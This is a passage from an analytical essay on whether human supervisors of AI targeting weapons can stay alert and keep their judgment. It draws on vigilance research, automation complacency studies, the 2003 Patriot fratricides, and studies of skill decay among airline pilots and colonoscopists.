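Problems arise when conditions change. If the enemy began using civilian trucks and accuracy fell from 99.9 to 95 percent, mistakes would rise from one every ten days to five a day. The lieutenant would hear about one every other day. By the time she had heard of two, the machine would have made about 20, and she would have very little experience of its failures to draw on. Getting to know an opaque system, as Wood and Rebera advise, is much easier when its operator sees its limits fairly often.

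Armed forces could improve her chances by checking more cases. If investigators established the truth about every recommendation, she would learn of a mistake by the machine that is right 99.9 percent of the time every ten days instead of every hundred. In war this would be expensive and often impossible.

An easier remedy is for the supervisor to decide each case before she sees the machine's answer, so that she learns from her own mistakes as well as the machine's. If she is wrong about one case in ten and learns the truth about ten cases a day, she will discover on average one of her own mistakes a day, however accurate the machine is. On plain questions of fact, such as whether a vehicle was military, she could check her answers immediately against those of an accurate machine. She learns less from a better machine only when her practice consists of checking its work.

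She wouldn't have time to do this for every case, since 100 recommendations in an eight-hour shift leave less than five minutes for each. But she could do it for a sample, and the armed force could concentrate its investigations on the same cases.

She also needs practice with correct recommendations. In the "naked soldier" cases that Wood and Rebera mention, an enemy soldier is a lawful target but is bathing or enjoying the sunshine when someone has him in their sights. A software recommendation to attack him would contain no factual mistake, but the officer would still have to decide whether to kill him. Wood and Rebera argue that such a sight can stop people even when they are not looking for a reason to hold fire.

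A supervisor who spares a man the machine has correctly identified as a target shows that supervisors can practise moral judgment even when the machine does not err. But no investigation will later reveal whether she was right to spare him, so she depends entirely on other people for guidance. She also has to see him first, because a list of coordinates with a confidence score will not lead anyone to spare him.

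### Soldiers who rarely decide

Vallor's comparison between supervisors and soldiers who decide for themselves is less unfavourable to supervisors than it appears, because most soldiers make few lethal decisions, as Hovd's point about the scarcity of combat implies. A supervisor who reviews 100 recommendations a day considers more possible attacks in a month than most infantry officers do in a career, though an infantry officer may have made a few decisions that he never forgets.

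In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009, when he was a US Army Ranger platoon leader. The fight had already lasted 20 hours, and radio intercepts showed that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom was nearly blinded by a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

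His role was closer to the lieutenant's than his rank and surroundings suggest. He authorised an attack based on what others told him, and all his sources agreed. So approving can affect a person deeply. In his case the feedback came over the radio within moments, it concerned men he knew, and he had to answer for it. A supervisor may learn of a similar mistake months later in a summary of several strikes, if at all. Armed forces could tell her sooner and show her the victims' faces, but they would have to be careful, because the knowledge can also injure her.

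Ramos made the mistake despite his experience, elite soldiers, air support and what he calls decades of doctrine. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision, at least in close ground combat. He argues that a machine compares patterns, while a soldier who sees a child crouching by a road considers what the child may be doing and why.

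The incident is weak support for that argument, since human judgment failed. It is also a single case, and a painful memory does not show that someone judges better afterwards. A leader who once fired on his own men may become more careful, or so hesitant that he endangers them in another way. Kahneman and Klein's conditions require many cases with clear results, which close combat rarely provides, though its decisions carry great moral weight. A supervisor tends to handle many cases, but each carries little moral weight.

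### Simulators and ethics training

Simulators can show supervisors the mistakes that a good machine seldom makes. *Is War Too Important to Be Left to Robots?* (2022), an opinion piece on Military.com, describes an exercise in which a targeting cell and a person imitating an AI aboard a Predator drone each decided when to shoot. An experienced operations officer led the cell, which consisted of intelligence staff, a lawyer and a public affairs specialist. The person imitating the AI followed strict criteria. Some problems mixed civilians with enemy fighters. The imitation AI was faster, but both sides were wrong about 20 percent of the time, generally in different situations.

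An error rate of one in five is useful for training, because a trainee who worked through 100 such problems would see about 20 mistakes and could discuss them all the same week. The lieutenant would wait 40 days to learn of 20 mistakes by the 95 percent machine, and 2,000 days to learn of 20 by the 99.9 percent machine. Because the two sides failed in different places, trainees could also learn when to trust each. But the exercise was small, and its designers had to decide which answers counted as right. When the hard question is whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, trainees learn the designers' moral judgment, which may not be good.

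Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, gives some support to Vallor's doubts about simulators, though he is criticising Annas and does not discuss weapons. He questions whether bravery in battle and bravery in the face of cancer are the same trait, and says soldiers often cope well with one kind of physical danger and badly with another. He also cites a very large study of moral education in which children who were honest in one type of situation were not much more likely to be honest in others.

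If character is this specific to situations, restraint in a simulator may not carry over to war. But restraint on patrol may not carry over to a console either, which counts against Vallor's belief that earlier combat experience prepares people to supervise. People would practise best in the setting where they will later have to act. This is easier for a supervisor than for an infantryman, because she can train at the same screen and with the same queue. An armed force could insert invented cases among the real ones and tell her only after she had decided. The decision would then feel real to her, unless she came to assume that every difficult case was a test.

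Some evidence suggests that ethics training changes what soldiers do. In a 2011 study in *The Lancet*, the US Army psychiatrist Christopher Warner and his colleagues surveyed random samples of an infantry brigade in Iraq before and three months after training in which leaders discussed film scenes with their soldiers. The share of soldiers who admitted needlessly damaging private property fell from about 14 percent to 5 percent, and more said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian. The training gave soldiers models and reasons, much as Annas recommends.

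The study had no comparison group, so part of the improvement may have come from a change in the fighting or from soldiers becoming more reluctant to admit misconduct. It also concerned how soldiers treated people they met face to face. A similar study of supervisors would need to follow them from the simulator to real operations and compare their decisions with those of untrained colleagues.

Warner's team also found that exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Soldiers who see more fighting have more opportunities to behave badly, so this does not prove that combat made them worse. But it is a serious difficulty for the view that practice in war builds virtue even without the guidance of good leaders.

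Armed forces also have to decide how good a supervisor needs to be. Stichter compares morality with driving, where the law requires competence and only a few people become experts. He thinks full virtue is probably just as rare, so an armed force that needs hundreds of supervisors can't expect them all to be exceptionally wise. It could reasonably expect supervisors to form their own view of a case, notice when something about it is unfamiliar, and pass it to someone more experienced if there is time. The more experienced officer must have judged similar cases herself, so the armed force would still need people with the experience Vallor describes, though fewer of them.

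## Whether supervisors stay alert

A supervisor must be paying attention to recognise an unfamiliar case when it appears, but a machine that is nearly always right gives her little reason to. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who watch for rare events. Their work helps show whether a soldier can learn to stay alert or whether her alertness depends mostly on how others designed her job.

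### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers often see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. They leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

Drawing on experiments by Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for at most about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

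Bainbridge's more serious objection applies even to a supervisor who never tires. A plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The lieutenant is in a similar position if her software combines radar, video and intercepted calls in a second. She can judge whether a strike on a truck looks reasonable, but not whether the software weighed the evidence properly.

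Operators also need time to understand what is going on. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been half-watching lacks that understanding when the alarm sounds and must act on very little information.

### How attention fades

Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of vigilance in 1948, prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. The longer people watched, the less likely they were to detect a brief target. This decline is usually called the vigilance decrement, and *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reviews 75 years of research on it. Psychologists have reproduced the decline many times, but mostly with simple sensory signals. The results are less consistent when people judge numbers or other symbols, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly to a lieutenant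 who reads reports and studies video.

Researchers also disagree about why supervisors lose alertness. Wohleber and colleagues (2019) contrast two explanations in their work on drone missions. Peter Hancock blames the displays in typical laboratory experiments, which he says bore people and take away their sense of control. Real workplaces need not copy those displays. Joel Warm and his colleagues blame automation itself, because it turns people from controllers into monitors however good the display is. Armed forces can solve much of the problem with better consoles if Hancock is right, but they have to change the job if Warm is right.

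*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation makes people complacent. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

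After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so fatigue alone cannot explain the lapses. They seem to have given their attention to the tasks that visibly needed it, and a steady system did not seem to need any.

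Complacency can be a sensible way to divide one's attention rather than a vice. A supervisor who must also answer the radio and write reports has good reason to look less often at a machine that has worked all month. But her attention still fails when she is the only safeguard. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

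### Four hours with little to do

Military supervisors often have too little to do. A Predator drone crew may watch a house for days, in shifts of up to 12 hours. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues simulated such work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Each participant supervised several uncrewed vehicles for four hours. Software planned most of the vehicles' movements and prompted them for a decision every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the participant's group.

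Hart's *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Hart tested 39 people in groups of three and had complete data for 30. They were 23 years old on average, and 43 percent had military experience. Each ran four vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Only four targets appeared in the four hours. The room had snacks, magazines, a second screen with internet access and two other people to talk to, and cameras recorded where everyone was looking.

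On average, participants were distracted almost half the time, and their attention to the task declined from hour to hour. They also made work for themselves, such as setting up extra searches, and all three groups spent about 11 percent of the time doing things in the simulation regardless of what the software required.

Distraction did less harm than one might expect. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the second best scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. He switched back and forth, looking at the screen often enough to help the software when it required input. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

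This result is encouraging only for jobs in which the machine prompts the supervisor for decisions. The software alerted participants when it needed a decision, so they could look away without missing much. A lieutenant who must approve each strike also gets a prompt, but a supervisor on the loop may get none before the machine attacks the wrong vehicle. The three main scores measured how well participants found, tracked and destroyed targets, but not whether they would stop an attack that should not happen, which matters most morally.

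### What newer research adds

Recent research supports the general picture, though it does not repeat these experiments with soldiers and modern AI. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 87 studies, published from 2000 to 2024, of how well people operating complex systems understand what is happening around them. The type of task was the factor most strongly associated with this awareness, and people with better awareness performed moderately better. This favours explanations based on the job, but an association across many kinds of work cannot show how much a particular job redesign would help.

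Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, go further and argue that lapses in attention are inevitable even for elite performers, such as soldiers and experienced meditators. They want designers to build systems around these limits instead of expecting training or willpower to remove them. Their paper is a critical commentary and reports no new experiment.

The closest recent evidence about AI itself comes from people who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users described typing prompts and approving actions without thinking about the content. Sometimes they chose to check less because little was at stake or time was short, and sometimes they did not notice that they had stopped checking. These are civilians describing their own behaviour, so the study cannot show how often soldiers do the same. But it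 does suggest that a log of approvals, or even of questions, is poor evidence that the lieutenant was paying attention.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares West Point cadets with the American public. It examines whether people rely too much or too little on AI advice, not whether they stay alert throughout a watch.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-known failure of supervision in combat involved Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. Its radar detects an object, and its software classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew see the object as a track on a display in their control station. They are supposed to combine the classification with what they know from other sources, judge whether the object is hostile and apply the rules of engagement.

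Patriot's crew are in the loop in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode they are on the loop, so Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. They can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley (2017) argues in *Patriot Wars* that automatic mode otherwise gives the crew few chances to influence a decision. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, and this report for the Center for a New American Security is the main source for what follows.

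Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, in a more crowded sky where objects are easier to mistake for one another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. Hawley says the Army came home full of confidence, then reduced its crews' training and experience.

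During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system shot down two allied aircraft, killing the three airmen aboard. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in that campaign, including these two. Patriot's software classified the first aircraft, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which the crew were allowed to fire on in self-defence.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Later, Patriot displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of radar interference. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but his batteries were in automatic mode, so once a launcher was ready, it fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a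 ballistic missile and found a US Navy F-18 instead.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He blames unwarranted trust, which commanders encouraged, and training that relied on what the board called "rote drills". Crews practised the procedures until they could pass, but rarely practised cases in which the system was wrong. He concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

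In 2004 the general in charge of Patriot training asked Hawley's laboratory how to make crews vigilant at the right moment, after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". But the shootdowns do not look like simple lapses of attention. The director noticed the false missile track and responded to it, but either forgot or did not know what mode the batteries were in. A fully alert officer with the same beliefs could have given the same order. The problem was that the crews lacked what Rebera and Wood call epistemic vigilance, the habit of questioning one's tools, and the Army had taught them not to question the Patriot system.

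Hawley also has a personal stake in the story, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. An investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Ding (2024) emphasizes the software more. He accepts that human error played a part, but argues that the malfunction arose from a disconnect between Army users and the contractors who developed Patriot, and that improving the Army's culture would not have prevented it. The two explanations are compatible, because a confusing system needs better-trained supervisors, but Ding's implies that even an excellent crew would have been hampered by its equipment.

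The Army now teaches crews that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications, trains them on incidents like those of 2003, and oversees engagement decisions more closely. However, Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, that soldiers still left the job before they became really proficient, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

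### What keeps people alert

Alerts are the simplest remedy. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (2012), Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested chimes in the same MIT laboratory, hoping to teach people the switching habit of the earlier experiment's second-best performer. Nine students each completed two four-hour sessions, one with doorbell-like chimes prompting them to look at the screen and one without. The chimes made no significant difference to attention or scores, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some participants found the reminders confusing when they were already watching.

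The chimes may have helped the most distracted participant, who scored above the group's average with them and below it without them, but that is only one person. Nine participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit for the whole group. Warnings tied to an event are more useful than regular chimes, but they work only for problems that the designers foresaw. For example, no alarm sounds when the software confidently classifies a vegetable truck as military.

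Parasuraman's experiment suggests a different remedy, which is to make the machine's failures more common. Participants whose system kept changing noticed far more failures than the others. Bainbridge had already warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because the operator will stop trusting it. A gentler version is to insert invented cases and identify them afterwards. The 99.9 percent machine makes one mistake every ten days, so with two invented mistakes a day the lieutenant would see 21 in ten days instead of one.

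The harm depends on how she acts on her new suspicion. If she vetoes one extra correct recommendation a day, she stops ten for every real mistake the machine makes. That may be acceptable when there is time for a second look at a truck, but not when the recommendation is to intercept a missile heading for a town. Invented cases can also be dangerous. An invented ballistic missile on the display of a Patriot battery in automatic mode would be much like the false track that led to the loss of the F-18. Armed forces should therefore insert test cases only where the weapon cannot act on them.

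A supervisor's other work also affects how well she pays attention. The MIT participants looked for something to do when they had too little, while Parasuraman's participants missed failures when they had other tasks to perform. The best extra work therefore keeps a supervisor's attention on what she is supervising. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The lieutenant could similarly assess some of the vehicles herself. Paperwork would keep her busy but draw her attention away from the road.

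The half-hour limit suggests rotating supervisors, but each one needs time to build up a picture of the situation. If the lieutenant and a colleague swapped every 30 minutes, and each needed 15 to 30 minutes to catch up before taking over, catching up would use between half and all of every break. Adding a third person would solve this, but each console would then need three people instead of one. Armed forces that adopt AI partly to save staff are unlikely to welcome that.

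Some designers instead propose software that estimates the supervisor's workload or fatigue from bodily and other signals, and takes over tasks when she seems overloaded. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and robot swarms, warns that she may not see why control has shifted. Her superiors may also use the data to decide on promotions or fitness for duty, and in a hierarchy she can hardly refuse to be monitored. If she fears such uses, she has a reason to hide her tiredness, which makes it harder to relieve her in time. The paper recommends strict limits on how the organisation uses the data.

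Explaining the machine's limits and retraining crews affect how much they trust it more than how alert they stay, since someone who knows a machine can fail may still stop watching it late at night. Hawley wants crews to work through difficult cases to learn when to rely on a system and when to check it more closely. This could plausibly reduce mistakes like those of 2003, but he gives no measure of how much the Army's revised training helped, and continuing mistakes in tests suggest it did not help enough. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

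Bainbridge thought that when failures unfold within seconds, no one can step in usefully, so the response has to be automatic and reliable. If designers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. For weapons, this would mean approving a fast defensive system only if its behaviour is acceptable without a supervisor's veto, and treating any veto as an extra safeguard.

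### A trait or a product of design

The evidence for vigilance as a personal trait comes mainly from differences between people doing similar jobs. Participants in Hart's experiment were distracted about 44 percent of the time, compared with only 12 percent in the study with the chimes, where the job was almost the same. The students in the chimes study had, on average, a low tendency to boredom, though they were also paid more for taking part. Conscientiousness was common among the best performers in the Cummings study, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*. Armed forces could select for such qualities. But Cummings pointed out that conscientious people may hesitate to fire, which might sometimes be an advantage in the lieutenant's job.

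Selecting alert people is different from making people alert through practice, and the results on practice are discouraging. The students in the chime study became less attentive with experience. They watched or worked on the simulation 58 percent of the time in their second session, against 64 percent across both sessions, and several said they no longer felt the need to monitor it so closely. They may have been right about a game with few events. But if the same happens on a real watch, soldiers would get into the habit of looking away over years of quiet shifts.

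Alertness is therefore better seen as mainly a product of task design, within limits that vary from person to person. The same person can be watchful or inattentive depending on what else she has to do, how long she has been watching and how often the machine fails. Ethicists who list vigilance among the supervisor's new virtues have a better case for epistemic vigilance, because crews can learn to ask what mode a system is in or what else a track might be. They can also learn to admit when they have stopped paying attention. Both habits require a design that gives crews time to ask questions and commanders who do not punish honest answers.

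A supervisor is responsible for what she misses if she sleeps on a watch she could reasonably have kept. But if her superiors put her in front of a nearly perfect machine for 12 hours with no relief, most of the fault is theirs, and reprimanding her won't help the next supervisor stay alert.

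## Skill decay and new skills in aviation and medicine

A supervisor who stays alert can still misjudge what she sees if she has lost the skill to judge it or never learned it. Vallor predicts this for soldiers, and Güneysu defends the prediction by pointing to occupations that automated earlier. The most useful evidence comes from airline pilots and doctors who look for growths in the bowel, because researchers can count their mistakes.

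*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the medical research, distinguishes the erosion of expertise that doctors already have from "upskilling inhibition", in which AI takes away opportunities to gain expertise. Both can happen alongside reskilling, even in a single military unit. A major who used to pick targets himself might get rusty while the lieutenant under him never learns to pick them, and both might become good at noticing when the software is unreliable. A refresher course might help the major, but the lieutenant would need to be taught from the start.

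### What airline pilots forget

In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising faults. American rules take this into account. After six months without flying, a pilot may no longer fly on instruments, but she can go almost two years and still fly alone by sight.

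Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) used a NASA simulator to test 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All 16 had trained thoroughly on basic instruments. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, but only two also switched off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. None practised navigating by radio beacons alone.

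The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. On the arrival they almost never strayed off course. They missed 8 percent of their assigned speeds with the autopilot on, and 15 or 23 percent when flying by hand, depending on whether they used the flight director. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 16 pilots, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which stores the whole route and moves the aircraft from one leg to the next. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one finished without a significant error.

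Casner's team also made instruments fail without the usual warnings. When one altimeter began to show the wrong height, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, yet 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. Five never compared it with the working altimeters, and all five strayed. The lieutenant might likewise say that a truck looks odd and then approve the strike because she no longer knows what to check. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Hawley had the same complaint about the training of Patriot crews.

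About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts more often wandered from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they let it run. This is plausible, but with 16 pilots the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to very strong. The wandering and the errors also occurred in the same session, so some pilots may simply have been distracted that day.

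More importantly, nobody tested these pilots before they began to use automation or compared them with pilots who still navigated by hand, so Casner's team infer the decay from the pilots' accounts of their early training. They also warn that their reassuring result on hand-flying may not hold for pilots with less thorough initial training. Later pilots could therefore lack a skill that these pilots learned but let decline.

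The US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines in 2013 to encourage more flying by hand, and in 2022 it issued broader guidance that also covers monitoring and the management of automated systems. The newer guidance fits Casner's findings better, because a pilot who only takes the controls for a few minutes while the computer still navigates does not practice the skills that had faded most.

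### A fall in detection in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. AI tools can now mark suspected growths on her screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance in late 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was on. They compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years'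 experience on average. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

Other things changed at the same time, as Budzyń's team acknowledge. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to see patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. The detection rate also fell most in the centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if chance had raised their rates in the earlier three months. The rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men. The men's drop was small enough to be chance.

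Detection in the examinations with AI was also lower than expected. Trials had suggested that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, so the same doctors seeing similar patients would be expected to reach about 36 percent with AI. The actual rate was 25.3 percent. Either the doctors had become worse even with AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would also explain part of the fall without AI. Budzyń's team also suggests that some of the gains in earlier trials may reflect a decline in the examinations without AI that served as the comparison.

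Even if the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost any skill. They still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń's team suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it. That is closer to the habit of deference that Ringquist and Thompson fear than to forgetting. The remedy would differ too, since a doctor who has stopped looking carefully does not need to relearn what an adenoma looks like.

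Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez grades the finding as a "signal", meaning that it suggests a hypothesis for better studies to test.

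### Studies that found no loss

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian trial. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth they judged to be at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent afterwards.

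The study therefore shows no sign of deskilling, but a modest loss remains possible. Its results for the experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland, to a rise of about two. The doctors also estimated the growths' size themselves, which is less reliable than a laboratory report.

The two studies also tested different situations, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both papers, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that wanted to give up AI, but it would not help a soldier whose software fails mid-shift, because she, like the Polish doctors, would have to take over while still used to having help.

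A Japanese study had a similar result to the Norwegian one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients over three years at a single centre where half the rooms had AI. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their examinations before the AI was introduced improved even when working without it, while the others neither improved nor declined. The team included developers of the AI system, and none of the doctors were beginners. The patients examined without AI also had 31 invasive cancers, compared with 16 in an equally large group examined with AI. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by the same researchers, attributes this to unmeasured differences between the patients. If so, those differences may also have affected the detection rates, a weakness shared with the Polish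 study.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the Japanese research, treats that research as reassuring. It explains the contrast with the Polish study partly by saying that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is a mistake because all the Polish doctors were experienced. Together, the three studies leave open whether AI reduces experienced doctors' skill at all. If it does, the loss is probably modest.

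### Learning with the machine

Skills that people never learn are harder to study, because researchers need to compare beginners who learned with AI to those who learned without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, which covered six Polish doctors. Three had trained with AI that highlighted growths, and three had trained without it. The researchers looked at the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor did without AI after training.

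When working without AI, the doctors who had trained with it did better than those who had not. They found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, against 30.3 percent for the others. They found sessile lesions, which lie flat against the bowel wall and are easy to miss, in 12.5 percent, against 7.1 percent. They also spent about a minute longer on each inspection, though inspection times were missing for 38 percent of patients. Orzeszko's team think frequent alerts taught the trainees to examine the bowel more thoroughly. If so, working with a machine can form a good habit that people keep when they work without it.

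But although the study covered 6,000 patients, it compared only six doctors, and one gifted or careless doctor in a group of three could produce much of the difference. The study also relied on past records instead of assigning trainees at random.

Larger studies mostly measure how well doctors do while the AI is on. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a randomised trial in which trainees with AI had a detection rate 13 percentage points higher than trainees without it. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports gains in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals. Performance with AI matters most for patients as long as the AI works, but it is not evidence of learning. In the Norwegian trial, the detection rate of the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI.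 Without it, their rate was 36.3 percent, which was no better than at the start after Pedersen's team adjusted for differences between patients.

Those doctors may also have missed some learning. They were still early in their careers, and on average about 17 months passed between their examinations in the first phase and those in the last. Without a comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, nobody can say whether they would have improved more without it. Upskilling inhibition could go unnoticed in this way, because a beginner's score can stay level or even rise while she learns less than she would have.

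*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* suggests that trainees, like the lieutenant, could commit to their own assessment before they see the algorithm's.

The Polish trainees' results give some support to Vallor's idea that software could improve soldiers' moral skill. But the trainees still steered the camera and decided what to remove. They did at least 500 examinations under supervision and could compare their findings with laboratory reports. An officer who receives a finished recommendation gets much less practice.

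### New skills in the cockpit and the clinic

Pilots have gained skills from automation too. They program a route before departure, check the computer's descent point against their own rough calculation, and compare each new course with the chart. They also have to know how the automated systems behave in combination, a skill that pilots of older aircraft did not need. Casner and colleagues suspected that some speed errors in their experiment came from pilots who misunderstood the automatic throttle when they used it without the autopilot. The Patriot director's order in 2003 went wrong for a similar reason.

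Doctors who use AI have to learn which alerts to ignore. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise*. The paper cites research in which the AI raised 26 or 27 false alarms in each colonoscopy, most of them very brief. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert. Mid-career doctors said that, after a long adjustment period, they learned to ignore false alarms and judge when to pay attention to the system. Most late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and stopped using the system, though several tried it again every few months to see if it had improved.

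The mid-career doctors seem to have acquired calibrated trust by relying on an older skill. They could dismiss a false alarm because they knew what a healthy bowel looks like. Beginners lacked that knowledge, so they had no good reason to dismiss one. This supports Vallor's claim that people need experience of a task before they can supervise a machine that does it. It also suggests that new skills may depend on old ones rather than replace them.

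Barkun's team describe their findings as preliminary. They did not measure whether the mid-career doctors were right to ignore the alerts they ignored, and some of the differences may come from age or attitudes to technology. A beginner might also learn to judge alerts by checking how each one turned out. That would take time and reliable feedback, which she has in colonoscopy because she can immediately look at the spot again.

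### From adenomas to moral judgment

The lieutenant's job resembles the parts of flying that pilots forgot, because she has to keep track of a situation, recognise that something is wrong and work out what to do about it. If moral judgment decays as navigation skills do, experienced officers will lose it unless they practise.

Aristotle held that people can forget a craft or a body of knowledge, though not practical wisdom. He had no data, but the idea is plausible for an officer's character. Someone who cares deeply about not killing farmers is unlikely to stop caring because of two years at a console. But she might well forget how farmers in that district load their trucks, or how to compare a video with a report from the ground, and then approve the wrong strike despite her good character.

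If this is right, newcomers face a greater moral risk than veterans, because they may never acquire practical wisdom, which Aristotle thought could not be lost. There is little medical evidence on newcomers, and the most direct study found a benefit.

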